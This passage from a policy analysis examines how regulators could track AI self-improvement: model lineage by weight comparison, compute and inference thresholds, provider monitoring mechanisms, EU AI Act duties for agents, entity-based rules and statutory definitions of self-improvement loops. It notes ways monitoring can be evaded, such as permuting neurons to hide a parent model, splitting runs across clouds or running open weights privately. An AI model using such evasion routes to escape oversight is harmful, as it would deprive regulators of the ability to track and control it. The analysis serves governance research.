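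Laufer and colleagues found model cards, which are documents describing a model, for 67 per cent of models in 2025. Nearly all models with declared relatives had one, so the undocumented models are mostly those whose parents are also unknown. A child's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivative models have cards with wording that suggests software wrote them. None of the metadata fields they describe records training compute.

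When the tags are missing, an investigator can compare the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a model is closer to its parent than to unrelated models. Horwitz and colleagues calculate the distance between each pair of models, layer by layer, and group the models into families. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, they measure how simple the difference between two models is, because each LoRA can make only a limited kind of change.

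Distance does not show which model came first, so the method also uses kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a set of numbers contains more extreme values. Kurtosis tended to rise during pre-training and fall during fine-tuning. An algorithm then looks for the family tree that best fits both the distances and the directions. The table shows how many links it got right, including their direction.

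| Test set | Models | Correct links |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, different ranks | 105 | 100% |
| LoRA, same rank | 105 | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | 105 | 94% |
| Mixture of LoRA and full fine-tuning | 105 | 83% |
| One deeper tree with five levels | 121 | 79% |

These sets contain image-recognition models that Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, so the results may not carry over to large language models. On five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method correctly identified all but one link. Accuracy fell by only 4 per cent when they compressed models by deleting 90 per cent of the weights.

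The method assumes that each model has one parent, and that the investigator knows how many families there are and whether each model's last training was more like pre-training or fine-tuning. If Model M has been heavily modified, the investigator might not know which kind of training it resembles, and so which direction rule to use. Horwitz and colleagues had to reverse the rule for Stable Diffusion because the later versions had become broader, as in pre-training. Someone who wants to hide the parent could also reorder the neurons in each layer and adjust the connections to match. The model would give the same answers, but a direct comparison of weights would show a large distance from the parent.

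Some tests check only whether two models are related. Separate training runs start from different random numbers, so an independence test looks for weights that are more alike than expected by chance. Output-based tests compare the models' behaviour. Horwitz and colleagues describe an earlier method that picks the likely parent from a list of candidates by comparing how the models respond to small changes. It needs sample inputs and much more compute, and does not show which model descends from the other.

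Comparing weights can't reveal distillation when the student is trained from scratch, because the student inherits no weights from the teacher. If someone fine-tunes Model M on a teacher's answers, comparing weights may identify Model M but won't identify the teacher. Comparing outputs might reveal a resemblance to the teacher, but two models can also answer alike because they learned from the same teacher or the same public data.

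### The compute behind the change

Even a perfect family tree would not show how much compute each step took. The weights file shows the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. The distance between a model's weights and its parent's is a poor measure of compute, because weight averaging can move a model a long way with almost no computation, while a long run with small updates may hardly move it. The compute used on rejected answers and abandoned variants also leaves no separate trace in the weights.

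Erben and colleagues suggest estimating compute from performance. A regulator could use scaling laws to look for models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report. This may expose a company that hides a large pre-training run. But an efficient self-improvement loop also produces such a model, so the regulator would flag the developer even if the reported figure was correct.

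Compute records have to come from the developer or whoever runs the hardware. For declared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could supplement the estimates based on chip use and model size with a third based on energy consumption. The first two can differ by a factor of two even when the developer reports honestly, so the researchers suggest treating a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. This check would not catch a developer who falsifies all the figures consistently.

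Cloud companies could provide a more independent check. Their billing records already show which chips a customer rents and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the compute used. Data traffic between the chips can help distinguish training from other work. Erben and colleagues warn that customers could split a run among several companies, and that the check is less useful when the AI developer and the cloud company belong to the same firm.

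To find undeclared runs, they discuss identity checks on large cloud customers, a register of large computing clusters, protection for whistleblowers and chips that log their own activity. The chip logs do not yet exist in a usable form. The revoked US order required reports on clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. Group 1 could finish its 3,000 rounds in six weeks with 512 H100s. A cloud company would probably notice a job of 500,000 GPU-hours, but the cluster would be far too small to appear in a register that used the US order's threshold.

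Cloud records also show roughly how much compute a customer used but not which model the customer started from, which is the opposite weakness to weight comparison. A cloud company could link the compute to a model by recording fingerprints of the weights at the start and end of a job. But this would require looking into customers' files, and Erben and colleagues already expect companies to resist less intrusive checks over confidentiality. Someone who owns the chips would leave no cloud record.

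### How much reporting is worth it

Recording the parent takes one tag, so there is little reason not to ask everyone who publishes a derivative model to do it. Recording compute is more work, and most of the 191,072 fine-tuning links that Laufer and colleagues counted probably involve too little compute to affect any total. A reporting minimum of 10^22 FLOP would exempt someone modifying Model M for the first 41 rounds, which would cost about $12,000 in total. The Athanor campaign, scaled up to Model M, would exceed this minimum, so whoever ran it would have to report its compute.

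If one group ran enough such campaigns to add a third of Model M's compute, a rule that added up that group's rounds would be enough, without figures from anyone else. A ledger across groups is necessary only if different groups build on each other's work many times. Laufer and colleagues describe one family, based on an IBM model, that has 147 members but spans only five generations, and most of the base model's direct descendants are compressed copies. Long chains of compute-intensive modifications by separate groups may still appear, but for now it is more urgent to settle whether one group's successive rounds should be counted together.

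## Proposals to count inference compute

A lineage record counts the compute used to produce a model's weights but not the compute used to run the model. Several researchers have considered counting inference compute too, but their proposals measure different things.

### Four things a rule could count

A rule could count the inference used on a single task. The person running the task knows how many attempts went into it, but a company that sells access to the model may not be able to tell that a hundred of the requests it receives are attempts at the same problem.

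A broader rule would count all the inference compute used in a deployment. The company running the service can get the total from its usage records, and the cloud provider that rents out the chips can estimate an upper limit.

A rule aimed at self-improvement might count only the inference an organisation uses for AI research, such as running agents that write training code. Cloud companies can't easily separate this from other work, so the organisation would have to report the figure.

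Lawmakers could also ask how much inference compute a model is built to use well. Like size, this is a property of the model, and the developer or an outside tester can measure it by raising the number of tokens allowed per task until scores stop improving.

| Quantity | Who can measure it | Example with Model M | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference per task | The user | A hundred attempts at a hard programming task | 8 × 10^18 |
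| Total inference per deployment | The company running the service | One day of a service with a billion queries | 8 × 10^22 |
| Inference for AI research | The organisation doing the research | A self-improvement loop that generates a trillion tokens | 8 × 10^22 |
| Inference the model can use well | The developer or a tester | The number of tokens at which scores level off | Depends on the task |

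### Why totals mislead

The two equal figures in the table show the problem with counting totals. Suppose a company builds a chat service on Model M that answers a billion queries a day with 1,000 tokens each. Generating those trillion tokens takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP a day, so the service uses 10^25 FLOP on inference in 125 days. Yet nobody has improved the model, and most of the queries may be routine ones, such as requests for recipes or homework help.

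A threshold on total inference compute would mostly identify popular products. A self-improvement loop that generates a total of one trillion tokens uses only as much inference compute as the chat service does in one day. A trillion tokens is enough for 100 of the fine-tuning rounds described earlier, in which Model M generates ten billion tokens and trains on the best billion. The $580 scaffold-rewriting run that raised Qwen's Polyglot score by 42 points used eight H100s for 40 hours. That is at most 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which the chat service uses in 21 minutes.

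Caputo proposes counting all compute used in a model's development and deployment when deciding whether it is a frontier model. Cloud companies would watch for customers whose inference compute exceeds the model's training compute by a set amount, and report them to a regulator unless they were authorised or trusted.

With the set amount at zero, the chat service would reach Model M's training compute of 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP after 45 days. A self-improvement loop would have to generate 45 trillion tokens to reach the same total. Exempting trusted companies would prevent a false alarm about the service, but the loop would still go unreported. The threshold also rises with the original training compute, so users of the open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could use about 56 times as much inference as users of Model M before anyone had to report it.

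Caputo concedes that the system might fail if people can reach dangerous capabilities without using extraordinary amounts of compute. The fine-tuning and scaffold experiments suggest this worry is realistic, at least for improvements on particular tasks.

### Converting inference into training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos avoid the popularity problem by measuring inference per request. They would convert any extra inference into equivalent training compute, using the exchange rates discussed earlier, and add it to the model's total. If that total exceeds the threshold, the law would treat the model as if its developer had trained it with that much compute.

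The proposal's baseline is the inference compute of a "compute-optimal" model, one whose size and amount of training data give the best performance for its training compute. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a baseline of about 10^11 FLOP. If its developer uses 10^15 FLOP for inference instead, this counts as three extra orders of magnitude of inference compute, worth about two of training compute. The model's total becomes 10^26 FLOP, above the European threshold.

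The example contains an error, because going from 10^11 to 10^15 is an increase of four orders of magnitude. This doesn't affect the conclusion, since three would be enough. A more serious problem is that the baseline of 10^11 FLOP is roughly the compute needed to generate a single token, although Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute as the amount used per request. By the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal model trained with 10^24 FLOP has about 91 billion parameters and uses 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per generated token.

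Read literally, the rule would cover almost any model of this size that writes a few paragraphs. A compute-optimal model with Model M's training budget would use 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token. When Model M writes an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens, it uses 8 × 10^13 FLOP, about 230 times that per-token figure. If three orders of magnitude of inference compute are equivalent to two of training compute, this counts as a 38-fold increase in training compute. Model M's total would rise to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, above both the European and the American thresholds.

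A regulator could correct this by defining a normal request, but the result would depend heavily on the definition. In the earlier example, an agent running on Model M processes a million tokens in one attempt at a hard programming task. If a normal request is 1,000 tokens, one attempt uses a thousand times the baseline. If a normal request is one whole attempt, Model M crosses the European threshold when a user makes three to five attempts at the same task, and five attempts cost $2 at the earlier price.

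The conversion also depends on the task. Model M could be above the threshold for programming, where search helps a lot, and below it for questions that require a fact it never learned. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that the exchange rate may differ between tasks. A law would have to specify which task determines the model's status. Choosing the task on which search helps most would cover many more models, while averaging over tasks could put a model below the threshold even if it is above it on a dangerous task.

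They also say that developers may find heavy inference too expensive to be a useful way around the law, since it raises the cost of every interaction. That matters less for a self-improvement loop that needs only a few very good answers. They expect enforcement to be hard in mathematics and coding, where search may replace three to four orders of magnitude of training compute. At those rates, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP could count as one trained with 10^25 or 10^26. In 2024 there were already hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP and more above 10^22, so regulators would have to monitor the inference use of a very large group.

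### Regulating the model or its use

In his first essay on the subject, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord objects to adding deployment inference to training compute. Thresholds are supposed to separate models that could be dangerous from models that can't be. If the total includes inference, the same model may be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. The law would then regulate how models are used instead of the models themselves, which Ord considers a different and harder task.

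The objection is also practical for an open-weight model, because Model M's developer cannot know that someone has used a downloaded copy to make five attempts at a programming task. If that user's inference changed the model's status for everyone, the developer would acquire duties because of a stranger's actions. If it changed the status only for that user, someone who had spent $2 would have to notify a regulator and assess systemic risks.

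Erben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their study for the European Commission's research centre. They leave inference techniques out of thresholds aimed at developers, because people adopt them downstream. They say a single threshold combining training and downstream inference could still be useful in some contexts, but do not work out how. Their proposal does count inference used during training, as the European rules already do to some extent.

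Their reason fits open-weight models better than closed ones. A company that runs its own closed model often decides how long the model may reason and how many attempts it makes. As both developer and deployer, the company has the records. A rule could require it to report the most inference it offers per task, without converting that figure into training compute. A regulator would then know how much inference to allow when testing the model, and the figure would not depend on how many customers the company has.

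### A lower threshold for models that reason

In his October 2025 report for the research organisation GovAI, Ord suggests, as an alternative, keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for ordinary models and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training enables them to use a lot of inference. A model's status would again depend on what the developer built, not on the user. If Model M's developer had trained it to reason at length, the lower threshold would cover it.

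Ord warns that this would make the rules more complex and the threshold less clear. Operations are easy to count, but it is harder to say when post-training has enabled heavy inference. A developer might teach a model to check its answers without intending it to reason for an hour. The law could instead use a test, such as whether scores still rise after a certain number of tokens, but a developer would know the result only after training.

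The lower threshold would also miss repeated sampling, which requires only many attempts and a way to check them. Because it needs no special post-training, a user can apply it to a version of Model M that its developer never trained to reason at length.

Someone could also download a version without reasoning training and add it. Scaled up to Model M, the whole Athanor campaign, including its reinforcement learning, would take at most 3 per cent of the original training compute. This could make Model M subject to the lower threshold while leaving the modifier far below the European one-third line. The law would have to specify whether the modifier or the original developer is then responsible for meeting the duties. If it covered the original version because others could easily add reasoning, the 10^24 threshold would in effect apply to nearly every open-weight language model trained with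 more compute than that.

That might still be a manageable number for a registration duty. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024, though there are probably more now. The case for expensive duties is weaker, because a model's ability to use more inference compute doesn't show what the model can do with it.

Ord's GovAI report also suggests relying more on tests of what models can do with large inference budgets. Such tests would avoid the need for a general exchange rate between training and inference compute, since testers could measure the effect of extra inference on the dangerous task directly. The EU's powers would allow this approach, but California's SB 53 would not. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute.

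### Inference used for AI research

A rule aimed at self-improvement should focus more on agents working inside AI companies than on chat services. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that frontier companies record how they divide their compute between pre-training, later training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and services for customers. It does not propose a limit on internal inference, which includes coding and research agents.

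A rise in the share of a company's inference compute that is used internally could suggest that AI systems are doing more of the research. Suppose a company uses 10 units of compute for internal inference and 90 to serve customers. If both figures triple, the internal share stays at 10 per cent. If internal inference instead rises to 60 units and customer inference to 140, the share rises to 30 per cent, which the company's growth alone would not explain.

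*Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates the measure's feasibility as moderate to high, because companies already track compute closely to control costs and plan their data centres. Assigning each use to a category is harder. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts and trains on them, so the same tokens could count as inference or as post-training. An employee may also use the same coding assistant to develop a new training method and to build a payment page. Outsiders could make rough estimates from a company's spending, but these would not show how the compute was divided among categories.

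Internal inference can also be a small part of the cost of automated research. In the Athanor campaign, the agents' inference made up 9 per cent of the combined cost of inference and GPU time. To show the scale of the research, a company would have to report the experiments that agents started as well as their inference, whether or not the experiments counted as training.

The measure suits a frontier company much better than a small group working with Model M. The group serves no customers, so all its inference is internal, and a high internal share doesn't show how well its loop works. The group may also have no reporting duties. Large companies could report a breakdown of compute alongside the summaries of internal risk that California already requires.

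Company-wide reports would also address the worry that a developer could run several rounds of self-improvement before outsiders learned of it. Ord argues that companies should disclose their systems' current capabilities and their plans to improve them. He also sees the lack of transparency as a reason to consider placing duties on companies instead of individual models. Such duties would not depend on identifying when one model becomes another.

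A legal limit on research inference would be a much larger step. *How to Catch a GPU* groups the numerical thresholds in international proposals into training compute, post-training compute and processing speed, with no category for inference. A limit would also encourage companies to label research inference as something else, and those labels would be the main evidence of what the inference was for.

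### What providers can record

Ansari made the most detailed study of the available tools, examining twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the inference stage. He rated each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and a less detailed survey of Amazon's Bedrock service. Fifteen received the top rating.

| Type | Mechanisms | Currently deployable | Examples |
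|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 6 | 4 | Token counts, customer identity |
| Verification | 7 | 4 | Signed records of tool use, visible reasoning |
| Enforcement | 7 | 7 | Rate limits, output filters, suspension |

The top rating means that a major provider already sells or uses the technical basis for a mechanism, not that a regulator could rely on it. For instance, Ansari gives the top rating to reports of capability evaluations, but no provider cryptographically signs the results, so outsiders have to trust whoever reports them. OpenAI has also scheduled the evaluation platform he cites to close on 30 November 2026.

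Counting tokens is among the most mature ways to measure inference compute. All four providers report the tokens used in each request and can count hidden reasoning separately from the visible answer. They need these figures to bill customers. Converting tokens into FLOP also requires the number of active parameters, which a provider may withhold from the public but could give to a regulator.

The providers also limit how fast customers can use their models. Anthropic's published limits go up to 10 million input tokens a minute. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take 69 days. A customer could get around such a limit by opening several accounts, unless the provider recognised that they belonged to the same customer.

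Providers may not keep records of customer activity long enough to reconstruct a slow self-improvement loop. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out of data retention. Google keeps such logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. A rule about total use over a year would require providers to keep running totals for longer than they keep the logs, though the totals need not include the text of any request.

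A cloud company that only rents out chips sees less, because its billing and traffic records may not show which model is running or how many tokens it generates. Erben and colleagues note that a large training run can stand out in such records because it uses tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network. Inference does not need this setup. A hundred independent attempts at a problem can run on a hundred separate machines, rented from different companies, with no data exchanged until someone compares the answers. Ord therefore expects identity checks on cloud customers and monitoring of large data centres to become less effective as inference matters more.

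Any fixed threshold for suspicious inference use will also become less useful as models improve. Ansari warns that a mechanism that recognises capable systems by their compute use may work now but miss more efficient systems later.

### How far to trust the ratings

Ansari assigned the ratings himself. A second person then rated the readiness of seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. The two agreed on five, and the second rater was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.53 unweighted and 0.74 when larger disagreements were given more weight. With only seven cases, neither figure is very precise. The second person rated only readiness, so the check doesn't support Ansari's separate judgments of how well the mechanisms would work against someone trying to evade them.

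For those judgments, he considers users, developers, people who fine-tune models, and people who deploy them for themselves or others. Each may have low, medium or high resources. Thirteen mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate against a state that deploys a model itself, though three offer partial protection: rate limits, signed records of tool use, and secure hardware that can prove which model it is running.

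The mechanisms fail against states mainly because states can run models on their own machines, outside the platforms that do the counting and filtering. With open weights, groups with far fewer resources than a state can do the same. The scaffold-rewriting run needed only eight GPUs. Ansari treats local use of open-weight models as a gap in coverage and does not rate it separately, so his fifteen deployable mechanisms provide little information about a group that downloads Model M and runs it privately.

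Fine-tuning can also remove controls that depend on the model's own behaviour, such as refusals of harmful requests. Controls outside the model, such as a separate filter or account suspension, can still work after fine-tuning as long as the person uses the provider's platform. Ansari rates evaluation reporting as adequate against fine-tuners, whatever their resources, because a new test should reveal that the model has changed. But he flags this rating for reconsideration because a capable fine-tuner could skip the test or submit a different model.

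### The privacy cost

A provider can count tokens without reading them. If it reports only the total for each account, a regulator learns how much each customer used but not what they asked. This is a modest intrusion, similar to a utility company reporting electricity use. But these totals can't distinguish a day of traffic on the chat service from a trillion-token self-improvement loop.

Telling self-improvement apart from ordinary use requires knowing what the inference is for. The timing and length of requests may help, since an automated loop probably looks different from millions of people asking questions. But a company that processes documents overnight may produce much the same pattern as a loop that writes training data. In uncertain cases, the provider or the regulator would have to examine the queries. Caputo accepts that this makes his proposal more intrusive than counting training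 runs.

Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to surveilling communications. He considers it unresolved whether existing privacy laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement. Secure hardware could in principle prove facts about a computation without revealing the query, but no legal framework yet requires companies to provide such proofs in a form that protects privacy. A query may also come from one country and run in a data centre in another, operated by a company from a third, so several governments may claim authority over the same record.

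Counting inference compute would mean recording ordinary customers' use of large services, while people with their own chips could avoid being recorded. That is hard to justify if the purpose is to find a small self-improvement loop, because the person running it can use an open-weight model on a private machine.

### What remains on private hardware

Ansari sees no shared system that could monitor inference on a private machine, and would rely on controls over the chips instead. Some networks also let people run a model across many computers owned by strangers, so no single machine handles a whole request.

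Some treaty proposals would limit computing speed, which could affect inference without counting it. The comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* includes three proposals that would require licensing or monitoring above a certain processing speed, equivalent to about 16, 100 and 1,000 H100s at peak speed. If these limits applied to whole clusters regardless of use, they would slow a private loop. At a tenth of peak speed, Model M would need 19 months to generate a trillion tokens on 16 H100s, and about nine days on 1,000. But the scaffold-rewriting run, on eight H100s, would be below all three limits.

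## Rules on model weights and rules on agent systems

One scaffold-rewriting run on eight H100s raised Qwen's score on the Polyglot programming exercises from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent without changing its weights. Suppose a group gets the same result with Model M. The agent now solves nearly twice as many problems, but the run doesn't count as a change under a law about models because the weights file is the same.

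Lawmakers could instead attach duties to the whole system, to the organisation behind it, or to the activity of running the loop.

| Regulated thing | Typical trigger | Covers | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Training compute | A large model, before anyone builds on it | Model M's new scaffold |
| System (model plus scaffold) | Intended purpose | An agent built for a sensitive use, such as hiring | A self-improving agent with an ordinary purpose |
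| Organisation | Yearly spending or revenue | A large developer's models, scaffolds and internal loops | A small group with downloaded weights |
| Activity | Running a self-modification loop | Anyone who runs one, on any model | Improvements that people make by hand |

### How the AI Act divides models from systems

The EU's AI Act has one chapter for general-purpose models and another for high-risk AI systems. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) defines an agent as a general-purpose model with added scaffolding, so both sets of rules can be relevant. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate category and are covered by the existing definitions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the duties for models and systems are independent, and a company that builds both has to meet both sets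 of duties.

The European Commission's guidelines divide the duties when different companies build the model and the agent. A developer that supplies a model in the EU is the model's provider, and a company that builds an agent on that model and markets it may be the provider of the system. If the developer first supplied the model outside the EU, the model counts as entering the EU market when the agent does. The developer is still the model's provider unless it has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU, in which case the Commission treats the agent's builder as the model's provider.

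Under this last rule, if Model M's developer excluded the EU, a company that sold a simple chatbot built on Model M there would have to document a model it had never trained or changed. This is odd, because a company that doubled Model M's performance with a new scaffold would have no duties as a model provider if the developer allowed use in the EU.

Such a scaffold does not make its builder a provider under the guidelines' test of whether a modification significantly changes a model's capabilities. That test applies to modifications of the model, and the scaffold leaves the model unchanged. *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls the one-third compute threshold directly relevant to people who build agents on existing models. This is true of those who also fine-tune the model, but a new scaffold adds no training compute.

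A model's original developer has to consider agents only if the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission says that the developer's risk management must then take account of the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. Model M is below 10^25 FLOP, so its developer would have this duty only if the Commission designated it as a model with systemic risk. A model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that choice. But designation would place the duties on the developer, who can't change the copies that other people have downloaded.

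The guidance has gaps even for the largest models. In *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati discuss harms that arise only when agents interact, even though no single output is harmful. The code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges such risks, but Gardhouse and Oueslati find no guidance in it on how to reduce them or on whether model providers are responsible.

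### What the builder of a self-improving agent owes

Under the AI Act, a system's duties depend mainly on its purpose and on who supplies or uses it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that an agentic architecture does not determine which duties apply. An agent that fixes bugs in its owner's software does not become high-risk by rewriting itself, while an agent that ranks job applicants may be high-risk even if its code never changes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the act but not necessarily high-risk ones.

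Builders of agents outside the high-risk class must still comply with the act's prohibitions, including those on harmful manipulation. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have also applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. The heavier duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

A group that only experiments with a self-rewriting agent will usually have no duties under the act. Article 2 exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company that uses the agent on its own software can't rely on these exemptions so easily. Ansari cites a study by Pistillo which found that the act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. Even so, the company's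 duties for a coding agent are light unless the agent has a high-risk purpose.

*Regulating AI Agents* finds a deeper problem in the act's tacit assumptions that a system has clear boundaries at deployment, a fairly stable level of risk and clearly divided human responsibilities. A self-rewriting agent fits none of these assumptions well. An inspector who examined the first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment would have seen a much weaker system than its best descendant two weeks later. The Commission describes its views on agents as preliminary.

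### Asking the developer to foresee the scaffold

Lawmakers can address scaffolds while keeping the duties on the model's developer, by requiring the developer to test for what other people might build. SB 1047 did this through its rules on post-training modifications. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*, similarly required a large developer to describe how it tested whether a frontier model "could be misused, modified, combined with other software" or used to create another foundation model in a way that would produce "critical risk". The bill did not define critical risk, though it defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from certain causes.

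The developer also had to keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. Each year it had to pay for an independent audit and review its safety protocol in light of changes in its models' capabilities. The next year's tests could therefore have covered a scaffold that nobody had thought of at release. A first violation could have cost the developer up to 5 per cent of what it had spent on compute for its frontier models, or $5 million if it had spent $100 million.

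The bill's definition of "deploy" would have mattered for self-improvement inside a company. A developer would have needed its protocol in place before deploying a model, and deployment included the developer's own use unless that use was reasonably necessary to train, develop or evaluate the model. A developer whose model was rewriting its own scaffold might have claimed this exception, but one using the model to build a successor probably could not have, because the exception covered only work on the same model.

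Although a developer can't predict every scaffold, it can run a scaffold-rewriting loop before release and see how much the scores rise. This costs about $600 for a small model, a trivial expense for a company that has spent $100 million on training. Coverage is the harder problem, because Model M's developer was below the bill's threshold and would not have had to run any such test.

### Regulating the organisation

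*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes regulating large AI companies instead of individual models. Its sample text covers companies that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plan to in the current one. The figure is illustrative.

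Ball and Ramakrishnan base much of their case on how hard it is to say when a model is new, since developers make models by fine-tuning, combining and scaffolding older ones. A duty to report every small change would be unworkable, but a general test of which changes matter could easily pick the wrong ones. They would have a covered company report regularly on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or deploys. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capability substantially. If a company's rewritten scaffold doubled its agent's performance, the company would have to report it whether or not anyone called the result a new model.

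Regulating the company also avoids some puzzles about successor models. Suppose a model above a compute threshold discovers a more efficient architecture, and the developer uses that architecture to train a second model that stays below the threshold. If the law regulates models, lawmakers have to decide whether the second model inherits the first model's status, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work. They don't need to answer these questions if the law covers the company itself.

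Some risks also come from combining systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons, and a weaker model that has this knowledge. Each may be fairly safe alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. In this respect, a self-rewriting agent is much more like a bank's product than like a medicine, which rarely changes this way after leaving the factory.

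But their sample text also has a gap. It counts spending on activities intended "to develop or train" advanced models on large, diverse datasets. A company that spent $2 billion a year building scaffolds for other companies' models could argue that none of this money counts. Adding agent systems to the definition would close this gap.

A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its research among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already disregard such divisions in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few companies.

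Ball and Ramakrishnan take the objection about smaller groups more seriously. The group with Model M could repeat the $580 scaffold run about 1.7 million times in a year, or train Model M from scratch more than 200 times, without reaching $1 billion. If dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, they say they have no "very good answer". A separate set of rules might work if only a manageable number of firms were involved. Strict limits on using or possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might fail without close international coordination. They are more confident about spending on defences for critical infrastructure, including defences that use frontier models.

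This gap is serious, but the approach is still useful. The companies above the threshold have the strongest models and by far the most compute for experiments, so they can run larger loops than anyone else. California already combines the two approaches to some extent, since its heavier duties apply only to companies with both a frontier model and $500 million in revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a similar hybrid a sensible intermediate step. In that hybrid, training one large model would bring the whole company under the rules.

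### Duties on whoever changes the model

A law could also place duties directly on the group that improves Model M. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a "downstream developer" as anyone who modifies another actor's model, whether by changing its weights or by building a scaffold around it. This definition includes people whom the European one-third rule leaves out.

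It also includes many people who pose no unusual risk. Williams and colleagues estimate that there are thousands of downstream developers, and note that one Microsoft service that allows modifications grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 during 2023. They would regulate a downstream developer only if its changes are likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and the extra duties would meaningfully reduce that risk. They list five kinds of criteria a law could use to find such cases. The table applies an example of each to the group that rewrites Model M's scaffold.

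| Criterion concerns | Example | The group with Model M |
|---|---|---|
| The downstream developer | More than a set number of employees | Probably too small |
| The modification | More than a set amount of compute | Adds no training compute and uses little inference |
| The modified model | The original safety case no longer holds | Covered, if Model M has a safety case |
| The original model | Trained with more than a set amount of compute | Depends on whether the line is below 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
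| The upstream developer | Permits significant modifications | Covered, like everyone else who modifies open weights |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is the most promising of these criteria for scaffolds because it concerns the result of the change. If the original developer had argued that Model M was safe because it could not complete a certain kind of cyberattack, a scaffold that let it complete one would bring the group under the rules. But the developer of a model below every threshold has no legal reason to write a safety case.

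Williams and colleagues also consider a general criterion, under which duties apply to people who have reason to believe their changes will probably make the risk unacceptable. This criterion needs fewer updates as techniques change, but people would be less sure whether the law covers them. Self-improvement adds to the uncertainty because the software chooses the changes, and its owner may not know what they enable until someone tests the agent.

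The main advantage of direct duties is that a regulator could act against the person who created the risk instead of relying on a distant developer. Well-meaning downstream developers would also know what the law expected of them, and a simple duty to register or document changes would give regulators information they now lack.

The costs fall hardest on small companies, which may leave the market or ignore the rules. A regulator would have far more people to supervise, and there may not be enough experts to write and check good safety cases. Downstream developers may also lack the information they need to find a problem. This is less of a problem with open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can examine them. Williams and colleagues found verified examples of harm from downstream modifications "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused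 the harm. On that evidence, registration is easier to justify than mandatory safety cases.

They expect rules on the original developers to be necessary, and would regulate downstream developers directly only where those developers can still raise risk too far. Many of the measures they list for original developers depend on controlling access to the model. A company that serves its model online can check customers' identities, watch for dangerous fine-tuning and close accounts. Model M's developer gave up these controls when it published the weights. The argument for regulating the downstream group is therefore strongest for open-weight models, where a regulator is also least likely to know that the group exists.

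### Can a law define a self-improvement loop?

An activity rule would apply to anyone who runs a self-improvement loop, whatever model they start from. For example, a statute could require people to register before running a process in which an AI system proposes, makes or selects changes to its own weights, scaffold or successor. This definition is broader than it sounds, because it could cover ordinary software work.

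In automatic prompt tuning, a language model generates new wordings of its own instructions and a program keeps whichever scores best. The prompt is part of the scaffold, so the definition covers a company that uses this method to make its customer-service chatbot more polite. Exempting prompts would leave a large loophole, since prompts can also contain instructions on how to plan, check answers and use tools.

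Whether the rule covers hyperparameter search depends on the word "own". Before a training run, developers often let a program try many settings, such as how far each update moves the weights, and keep the best. The rule would not apply to a simple search program, because it changes another model. If an agent running on Model M chose the same settings for Model M's next fine-tuning round, the rule would apply, even though the training runs were identical. The rule would not apply to the Athanor campaign, in which copies of Claude improved a Qwen model. Dropping the word "own" would bring Athanor under the rule, but it could also bring in much routine machine learning, because many search programs use statistical models that a broad legal definition of AI would cover.

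When a coding agent edits its own tools, it is unclear how long a change must last to count under the statute. Many agents write a small script to finish a job and then discard it. The statute could exclude these scripts by counting only changes that remain after the task. But that rule would also cover an agent that saves a note of which command runs the tests, because the note changes how the agent behaves later. If the statute exempts notes, a self-improvement loop can avoid the rule by storing its improvements as notes.

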